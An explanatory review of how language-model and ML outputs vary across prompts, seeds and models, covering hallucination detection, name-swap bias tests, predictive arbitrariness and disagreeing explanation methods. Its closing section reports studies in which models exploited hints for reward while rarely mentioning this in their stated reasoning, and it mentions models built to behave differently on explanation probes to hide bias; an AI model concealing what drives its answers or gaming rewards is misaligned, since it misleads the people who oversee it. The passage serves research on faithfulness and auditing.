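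A specification curve has the same weakness, because it can show only the choices that someone thought to record. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' analyses did not fit the fixed categories used for their curves. In one case, an unlisted decision changed the conclusion.

Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing a specification curve with every AI-generated analysis, along with the exact prompts. They also show how agents can test whether a published method leaves out important details. They gave agents the documented method of one team from the soccer experiment and let them make the remaining choices. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the choices the team had left unstated made little difference to its result.

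## How is instability related to hallucination?

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the input doesn't support. Some hallucinations are guesses that change from one attempt to the next, while others are errors that the model repeats every time.

Ganesh and colleagues found both a stable and an unstable error on one question in Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The question is about a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant, has a fever and joint pain, and is tested for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B and its post-trained version, Llama 3 8B Instruct, made the same mistake. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama 3 8B's answer kept changing, but the Instruct version gave tetracycline every time. Tetracycline is an antibiotic that, unlike amoxicillin, has known risks in pregnancy.

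A model guesses when training has left it without a clear answer. Its probability is spread over several answers, so sampling, wording or even rounding can determine which one the user sees. A model repeats an error when most of the probability is on one wrong answer. This may happen because the training data contains a popular myth or outdated information, or because the model consistently misreads the question. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that the model learned the better-known story, but they inferred this from web searches and did not examine the training data.

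The two kinds of error also do different harm. If a model guesses, two doctors can get conflicting advice about the same patient, and someone who wants a particular answer can keep asking until the model gives it. Asking again can also expose the guess. If a model repeats the same error, everyone gets the same misinformation and asking again seems to confirm it, so only an outside source can expose the error.

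### Similar accuracy, different errors

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 open models on eight benchmarks to see how many answers depended on the prompt. For Med-HALT, they presented each question with its options in 20 different orders. For TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, they started the prompt with six example questions and answers in 50 different orders. The table shows the largest model from each of six families, with the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts in brackets.

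| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA conflict share | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT conflict share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 20.1% (1.3) | 22.9% | 29.0% (0.4) | 52.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 20.3% (0.9) | 19.6% | 28.2% (0.4) | 50.1% |
| Bloom 7.1B | 23.2% (1.3) | 18.4% | 28.5% (0.6) | 56.4% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0% (1.0) | 21.8% | 34.8% (0.4) | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3% (0.8) | 17.1% | 34.6% (0.2) | 31.0% |
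| OPT 30B | 22.6% (0.9) | 23.4% | 28.3% (0.4) | 50.0% |

On Med-HALT, accuracy typically varied by less than half a percentage point, yet five of the six models gave conflicting answers to at least half the questions. The two Llama models were almost equally accurate, but Llama 2 changed its answer on nearly twice as many questions as the other.

To separate guesses from repeated errors, Ganesh and colleagues sort questions into three groups:

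- **Prompt-agnostic factuality:** the answer is consistent and correct.
- **Prompt-agnostic errors:** the answer is consistent and wrong.
- **Randomness:** the answer depends on the prompt, even if it was correct with the benchmark's original wording.

An answer counts as consistent if pairwise agreement across prompts is at least 0.8, which means at most two of 20 prompts can produce a different answer. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, accuracy was typically 25% to 30%, but the models were consistently correct on only 15% to 20% of questions. Ordinary accuracy therefore included some correct answers that would have changed with a different prompt.

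Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, while Med-HALT produced far more randomness. This makes sense because TruthfulQA uses questions with popular wrong answers, while a model that knows little medicine has to guess. But the prompts were also varied differently. Med-HALT's options were reordered, which can change an answer just because a model tends to pick a certain letter, whereas TruthfulQA's options stayed the same. Some of the contrast may therefore come from how the prompts were changed rather than from the questions.

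The results have other limits. All the tests were multiple choice, while people usually ask chatbots for free text. Most of the models date from 2021 to 2023, and the newest are from 2024. Because a single deviation counts as a conflict, a model with a conflict share above 50% wasn't necessarily guessing on most questions. Some of the consistent "errors" are also debatable. One model lost a mark for listing Enrico Fermi among American winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, although the Italian-born Fermi became a US citizen.

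A common remedy for hallucination is retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues tested retrieval on two benchmarks based on Wikipedia, with ten paraphrases of each question. More answers became consistently correct, but many consistent errors turned into random ones, and a smaller number of random answers turned into consistent errors. The search program matched words, so different paraphrases could bring up different documents. This happened more often on questions with unstable answers.

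The researchers didn't check whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some changes in the documents and answers may have been appropriate. Turning a repeated error into a random one can also be an improvement, because a user who asks twice may then notice that something is wrong.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Counting different answers is easy in a multiple-choice test. In free text, "three days" and "72 hours" look different but mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure that compares meanings instead of words. It works in three steps:

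1. The software asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, at temperature 1.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model judges this.
3. It calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

If P(C) is the share of answers in group C, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

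Suppose a company's assistant answers the question "How long does a refund take?" ten times. Five answers mean three days, three mean a week and two mean a month. Then

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

The entropy is measured in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. If all ten answers mean three days, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, even if refunds actually take two weeks and all ten answers are wrong.

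This version needs only the answers. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, but the two performed similarly.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six open models on five sets of questions. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the word sequences and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

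For longer texts, the software splits a passage into separate claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and has the model answer those questions several times. When used to check 150 claims in GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method again did better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

The grouping can fail when answers differ in how specific they are. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B Chat sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

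Semantic entropy's accuracy also depends on the test. In *BEACON* (2026), it scored only 0.595 on a different benchmark, while a detector that combined it with 30 other signals reached 0.825 in its best run. The detector's developers made this comparison, so it may not be typical.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Their tests still counted every kind of error, which probably lowered the measure's score.

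### Disagreement as a warning for agents

An agent can show uncertainty through its actions as well as its answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta ran agents based on four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from several documents. Given identical inputs, the agents took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model.

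Agents were 82% to 87% accurate when they followed at most two different sequences of steps across runs, and 41% to 65% accurate when they followed four or more. Harder questions probably cause both more variation and more errors, but the gap remained after Mehta controlled for difficulty. The Llama agent's runs first diverged at the second step on about half of the questions, so a developer may be able to detect a problem before the agent finishes.

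The signal is useful but far from conclusive. Its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.78, and even the consistent agents were wrong 13% to 18% of the time.

### Errors that every sample repeats

In a pilot study, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions. Semantic entropy can't distinguish these errors from confident correct answers.

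*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if a model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning. The study compared nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion weights, on two sets of science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking for disagreement would therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes in larger models.

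Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on models with 7 to 12 billion weights, plus one with 14 billion. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
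| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal vectors | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy fails largely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. The sampled answers don't disagree, so their entropy is about 0, and correct answers can't have less. The drop in the other detectors' performance is more informative because they don't compare samples. Even the trained classifier was worse at distinguishing self-consistent errors from correct answers than it was with other errors.

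Ganesh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing four detection methods on three benchmarks. The average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six. Their conclusion that the methods detect consistency rather than correctness is too strong as a general claim, since scores did differ by correctness in half of the comparisons. But none of those six was on TruthfulQA, where most errors are consistent.

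An error that looks self-consistent can still be unstable, because 15 samples at a low temperature can miss an answer the model gives only occasionally. Tan and colleagues also kept the wording fixed, and a paraphrase might have changed some answers.

The cause of self-consistent errors is unclear. Tan and colleagues suggest they may come from popular misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Popular misconceptions probably don't explain all of them, since Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated one.

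### Does scoring reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes some false statements likely, and that the usual way of scoring models then encourages them to guess rather than say they don't know.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A famous person's birthday appears many times in the training data, but an obscure person's may appear once or never, and the model can't work it out from a pattern.

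The mathematical argument compares generating statements with judging them. Suppose a classifier has to separate true statements from an equal number of random false ones. A language model can do this job by accepting every statement whose probability exceeds a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small corrections,

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misclassified statements

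For a birthday the model has never seen, the classifier can only guess at random and is wrong half of the time. The model's own answer is then almost certainly false, which fits the odds of guessing one date out of 365.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also estimates how common such facts are. It uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how many others are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

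This result assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur. Pretraining encourages calibration. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would predict text very badly. A calibrated model that doesn't know a person's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, so its answers should change from one sample to the next.

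Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give partial credit.

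They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose an average of 3 points by answering, so it should say "I don't know".

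The usual scoring may also encourage a model to make the same guess every time. Suppose a calibrated model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It will be right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) if it samples in those proportions, but 50% of the time if it always picks the most likely answer. Training that rewards accuracy could therefore turn visible uncertainty into a consistent answer that is wrong half the time, with a semantic entropy of 0. This is a prediction from the argument about scoring, not a measured result. It fits OpenAI's earlier finding, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards.

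*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives scoring a smaller role, arguing that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination and that scoring makes the problem worse. It also points out that people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident ones, so a model could still learn to guess confidently even if benchmarks stopped rewarding it.

Some researchers argue that hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else. This system would never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful than a chatbot. The two claims are compatible if "I don't know" counts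 as a failure to match the correct answer but not as a false statement.

Confidence targets would also do little to reduce repeated errors, because they work only if a model's confidence reflects its chance of being right. A model that gives a popular myth a probability of 0.95 would still state it when the target is 0.9, and would repeat it each time.

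## How is instability related to bias?

A lender's model can treat two groups unequally even if it approves the same share of each. Suppose it approves 60% of applicants in both group A and group B. The lender retrains it with a new random seed, and it again approves 60% of each group, but it reverses 2% of the decisions in group A and 10% in group B. Since the approval rates stay the same, half of the reversals in each group are new rejections. With 1,000 applicants in each group, 10 people in group A lose a loan and 10 gain one, compared with 50 and 50 in group B. An approved applicant in group B is therefore five times as likely as one in group A to lose the loan because of the new seed.

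Unequal arbitrariness means that one group's decisions depend more on chance than another's. It differs from systematic bias, in which a social cue, such as a name, a dialect or a stated race, moves a model's answers in one direction. Comparing approval rates between groups can reveal systematic bias but not unequal arbitrariness, because the chance gains and losses within each group cancel out.

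### Changing only the name

To look for systematic bias, researchers often use a paired test. They give a model two versions of the same case that differ only in a social cue, such as two identical job applications from "Emily" and "Lakisha". Let b be the number of pairs in which only Emily's application succeeds, c the number in which only Lakisha's does, and N the total number of pairs. Then

gap = (b − c) / N

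flip rate = (b + c) / N

The gap measures direction, and the flip rate measures how often the decision differs when the name is swapped. They are related in the same way as net change and INS, so the gap can be zero even when the flip rate is high.

Some flips would occur even without bias. If a model accepts a candidate with probability p whatever the name, two independent runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 42% for p = 0.7. As with INS, this noise inflates the flip rate but mostly cancels out in the gap, so testers need to compare the flip rate between names with the flip rate between identical runs.

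This noise floor can be high for important decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which a clinical agent chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving patients to intensive care and 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs. A name swap that changed 15% of decisions about controlled drugs would therefore not be evidence of bias.

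The best-known early test used dialect instead of names. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave 12 models short texts in African American English or standardized American English and asked for judgments about the writers. In a hypothetical trial where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standardized American English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English users and 22.8% of standardized American English users.

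Hofmann and colleagues used several prompts because they knew small changes in wording could affect the results. The percentages combine paired texts, which were translations of each other, with texts that also differed in content. The two kinds gave similar results. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and are now old. When asked directly about African Americans, the newest produced only positive descriptions, which is why later researchers often use indirect cues.

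### Recent tests in hiring

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real job postings. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The models decided whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The table shows five of the models, and its last column is calculated from the counts.

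| Model | Only the White name succeeded | Only the Black name succeeded | Gap, in points | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favored White names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black names, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no significant gap.

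The models rank differently by flip rate than by gap. Gemma has a statistically significant gap and gpt-oss-120b doesn't, but gpt-oss-120b gave different decisions about identical candidates five times as often. A regulator who looked only at gaps would prefer the less consistent model. However, Gao and colleagues treated temperature 0 as deterministic and did not report any reruns of identical prompts, so some of these flips may have nothing to do with names.

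In many companies, one model summarizes a résumé before a person or another model judges it. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write almost a million summaries of synthetic résumés, using names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one on how well the candidate suited the job. Two of the models, Gemma and GPT-4o mini, then scored the candidates from 1 to 10.

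When the judges read the original résumés, some groups scored systematically higher than others. When GPT-4o mini read only the evaluative sentence, the differences between groups disappeared, but the share of candidates whose scores varied by at least two points across the eight names rose from 5.4% to 14.0%. Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability. Some increase was likely anyway, because the eight résumés differed only in the name, while the eight sentences could all be worded differently.

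Much of the variation in wording also occurs when the model is rerun on identical input. Of the cases where changing the name caused an unusually large change in the tone of the evaluative sentence, 72% to 88% also showed an unusually large change when the name stayed the same, compared with about 20% of all cases. A company could therefore find most of these cases by generating each summary twice, without knowing any candidate's race. Names still seem to matter somewhat, since large changes were more common between two names associated with different races than between two associated with the same race.

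### Recent tests in medicine

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency cases based on hospital records. The cases included 9,346 pairs that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Swapping these details changed the rating in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1 Nano and in 43.8% for Nemotron 3 Super.

Nemotron's changes were almost balanced, with a slight tendency to rate men as less urgent. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the less urgent rating to the woman about twice as often as to the man. The flips can't all be noise, at least for Gemini 3 Flash. Removing the name, age and gender cut its flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% measured for identical reruns.

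Young and Matthews found no significant bias by race or sex in a study of pain treatment. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 cases, and either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the number of tests, and every difference in pain ratings was reliably smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because a smaller experiment with four models couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

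The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses under one configuration and 93% under another. Some of that range may come from differences in prompt format and serving software.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), however, audited nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and found medically unsupported differences by race, housing and income. This doesn't contradict the pain study, because the audit covered more social cues and more kinds of decision. The null result for pain ratings doesn't rule out bias in decisions about medical tests or referrals, or in the treatment of homeless patients.

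### Fairness measurements are unstable too

A measured gap between groups can depend on how the tester signals a person's identity. Young and Matthews cite an analysis of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias. In *EQUITRIAGE*, changing only the stated gender, not the name, removed the directional difference in Gemini's ratings but not in DeepSeek's.

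The form of the question also affects a model's output. Young and Matthews also describe a preregistered study of hiring, lending and medical triage that found no significant differences between names in 36 planned comparisons after correction. Switching from rating applicants to ranking them had effects about as large as the differences between names. Ranking may add order effects like those in multiple-choice tests. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the flip rate in four of the five triage models, although reasoning made exam answers less sensitive to irrelevant text.

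Retraining can also change the gap in approval rates between the groups. Suppose the lender measures approval rates on 500 people from each group. If reversals are independent and equally likely in both directions, the rate in group B, where 10% of decisions reverse, will change by √(0.10/500), or about 1.4 points, in a typical retraining. Group A's rate will change by 0.6 points, and the gap by about 1.5 points. Two lenders could therefore use the same data and method and report noticeably different gaps.

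In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in datasets that fairness researchers often use. They typically trained 101 models per experiment, each on a different random resample of the training data, and calculated pairwise agreement for each person in the test set. Because the training data varied, this measures more than predictive multiplicity. In COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether American defendants will reoffend, about half the people had agreement below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the prediction was close to a coin toss. The problem affected White and non-White defendants equally. In Old Adult, a dataset for predicting income, predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

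Cooper and colleagues then combined the models into an ensemble that abstains when agreement is below 0.75. With 101 models, it answers only if at least 87 give the same prediction. The table shows the difference in error rates between two groups, in percentage points, before and after abstaining.

| Data | Groups | Error | Average of single models | Ensemble that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
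| Old Adult | Women and men | False negatives | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| New York mortgages | Hispanic and non-Hispanic | False negatives | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| COMPAS | White and non-White | False positives | 2.1 | 3.0 |

Error rates fell for every group, but the gap narrowed only in Old Adult. The change for COMPAS is small compared with the variation between test splits. These examples don't support the paper's claim that reducing arbitrariness leads to fairness. They better support its other main claim, that gaps in these datasets are usually small when researchers average over many models, but studies based on a few models can report much larger ones.

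An individual model can be unfair even when the average gap across models is small. If half of the models disadvantage one group by 8 points and the other half disadvantage the other group by 8 points, the average gap is zero, but a court that uses any one of these models will have an 8-point gap. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single model that achieves the average, which is one reason to use an ensemble.

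The error rates after abstaining also leave out the people who received no prediction. In Old Adult, the models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of them, compared with 17% of everyone. Someone still has to decide these cases, and the table doesn't show whether those decisions would be fair. With one type of model, the ensemble would have abstained on almost half of the people in COMPAS.

### Why disagreement can be milder than the worst case

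In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found much less disagreement in real prison data. Catalonia has used a risk assessment system called RisCanvi since 2009. The researchers collected records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and trained simple scoring models to predict who would return to prison for a crime committed within five years. They kept 78 models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups.

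They also proved how much any set of models must agree. Suppose K models make yes-or-no predictions and r of them are wrong about a person. The other K − r are right, so r(K − r) pairs of models disagree. This number grows fastest when errors are spread evenly over people. If μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point, then

average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

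For example, if ten models are each wrong about 30% of people, μ is 3 and δ is 0. In the worst case, exactly three models are wrong about every person, so 21 of the 45 pairs disagree and agreement is 53%. But if all ten models are wrong about the same 30% of people, agreement is 100%, even though accuracy is the same.

With 78 models and an error rate of 35%, roughly that of the basic scoring model on people released in 2019, the formula guarantees only about 54% agreement. Actual agreement was 91%, and all 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people. The models weighted the risk factors quite differently, but their errors largely overlapped. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

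One likely reason is that Singh and Castillo didn't allow any risk factor to lower a person's score. Someone with almost no risk factors gets a low score under nearly any set of weights. The 78 models also came from only ten starting solutions, so other equally good models might disagree more. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that their result doesn't show whether some acceptable model could reverse a particular person's prediction.

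One proposal for settling the remaining disagreements is to give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favor the accused. Compared with the basic model, this policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders labeled high risk from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders labeled low risk from 17.0% to 31.1%. Accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.2%, but labeling everyone low risk would also be right about 71% of the time. The case for the policy therefore depends mainly on who should bear the risk when predictions are uncertain.

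### Is the same mistake everywhere worse?

Removing arbitrariness can cause a different harm if every institution adopts the same model. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If they share a model, the same 10% can't get a loan from any of the five. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a creditworthy applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same, but with independent errors almost every creditworthy applicant can get a loan by applying elsewhere.

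In their review of multiplicity, Ganesh and colleagues call this concentration of outcomes homogenization. It can arise without a shared model, because developers who follow the same conventions may build models that behave alike. They cite the argument, made by Creel and Hellman among others, that deliberate randomness can help, but they distinguish such randomness from uncontrolled arbitrariness, which nobody chose and which may have gone unnoticed.

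The argument works best when people can apply to several institutions whose errors are independent. The Catalan models' errors overlapped heavily, so using a different model at each lender might help much less than the calculation suggests. A prisoner also can't ask a second prison system for a better score. Randomness can itself be unfair if it mostly affects one group, as it does applicants in group B. Singh and Castillo note that people affected by such decisions often dislike randomness. A lender that wants to use chance could limit it to applicants near the threshold and check that both groups face it equally often.

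## Why do explanations often fail to reveal the cause?

A rejected loan applicant may ask what she would have to change to be approved. In this sense, an explanation reveals the cause of a decision if it correctly predicts what would have changed the decision. Developers usually offer scores for how much each input contributed, reasons the model itself writes, or features researchers have found inside the network. Any of these can look convincing without identifying the cause.

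### Dividing the credit between features

In the toy complaint sorter, mentions of money (m) and of a deadline (d) always occur together. The rules "use m", "use d" and "average m and d" all give a score of 1 when both features are 1. But m gets all the credit for that score under "use m", d gets all of it under "use d", and each gets half under the average.

The usual way to divide the credit is with Shapley values, which come from game theory. The software reveals the features one at a time and records how much the score changes with each. It does this for every possible order and takes the average:

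credit for feature i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the score when only those features are known. The table adds a fourth rule that also fits the training data, "multiply m by d". Under this rule the score stays at 0 until both features are revealed, so whichever is revealed second gets all the credit, and each feature gets half the credit on average.

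| Rule | Credit for m and d when both are 1 | Score for money but no deadline | Score for a deadline but no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use m** | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Use d** | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Multiply** | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A model that averages and one that multiplies produce the same explanation, even though they treat a message that mentions money but no deadline differently. Identical explanations therefore don't show that two models work the same way.

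The calculation also needs a score for messages in which a feature is unknown. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe two common solutions in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The interventional version replaces the unknown feature with values from other messages, whether or not the combination is realistic. The conditional version averages only over messages that match the known features.

Suppose half of the old messages are urgent and the sorter uses only m. The average score is 0.5 and an urgent message scores 1, which leaves 0.5 of credit to divide between the features. The interventional version gives all of it to m. The conditional version gives 0.25 to each feature, because m can be worked out from d. It would give the same split for all four rules, since they give identical scores to every message that actually occurs. The interventional version describes which features the rule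 uses, while the conditional version describes how much each feature reveals about the score. The two are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, so a Shapley value means little unless it is reported with the method used to calculate it.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models. Two methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, alter the input many times and record the outputs. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the results, and KernelSHAP uses them to estimate Shapley values. The other four use gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input value.

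For a neural network trained on COMPAS, the data on American defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of only 0.001. In a survey about how people resolve such conflicts, 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule, such as always trusting a favorite method, or no way of deciding.

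Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with the output 1 − e^(−5x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. A plain gradient measures only that slope, so it makes x look unimportant, while Integrated Gradients adds up the slope along the whole path and gives x a score of 0.993. Both scores are correct. If x is an applicant's income, a little more would hardly help her, but with no income she would be rejected. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and treat missing features in the same way before concluding that they really disagree.

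Even a single explanation method can give different scores if the data is stored differently, much as formatting changes a language model's internal vectors. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that grouping numbers into ranges changed the scores from LIME. LIME's measure of how well its linear formula imitates the model stayed almost constant, so it did not reveal the change.

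Developers can also exploit these methods to hide bias. LIME and KernelSHAP test a model on artificial combinations of values, which a model can learn to recognise. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier research in which models discriminated on realistic data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs, so the explanations looked harmless.

### One decision, two models, two reasons

Switching models can change the explanation even when the decision stays the same. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 datasets. Four were based on decision trees, and the fifth was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Thackshanaramana then compared the models' estimated Shapley values in cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the 93,510 pairwise comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models'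 Shapley values was below 0.5, and in 76.8% the models differed on at least one of the top three features.

Pairs of tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree-based model paired with the logistic regression. In an example from COMPAS, a tree-based model and the logistic regression both rated a defendant as high risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the logistic regression.

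The models in this study only had to agree on a yes-or-no label. They could still assign different probabilities, or disagree about a slightly different defendant, so each explanation may accurately describe its own model. The study also estimated Shapley values with one algorithm for the trees and another for the logistic regression, which may account for part of the gap between 0.68 and 0.42. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

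In their review of multiplicity, Ganesh and colleagues point out that advice based on one model often fails with another. A lender might tell a rejected applicant to pay off her credit card, then retrain its model before she applies again. She could follow the advice and still be rejected, even though it was correct when she received it.

### Does a model's stated reasoning mention the cause?

It is natural to read a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer. The hint test checks whether the record leaves out something important. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint:

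faithfulness rate = (switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

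Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and by its judgments the models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young used a second procedure that searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models. The table compares the two procedures for the five kinds of hint that added text to the question.

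| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favors this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
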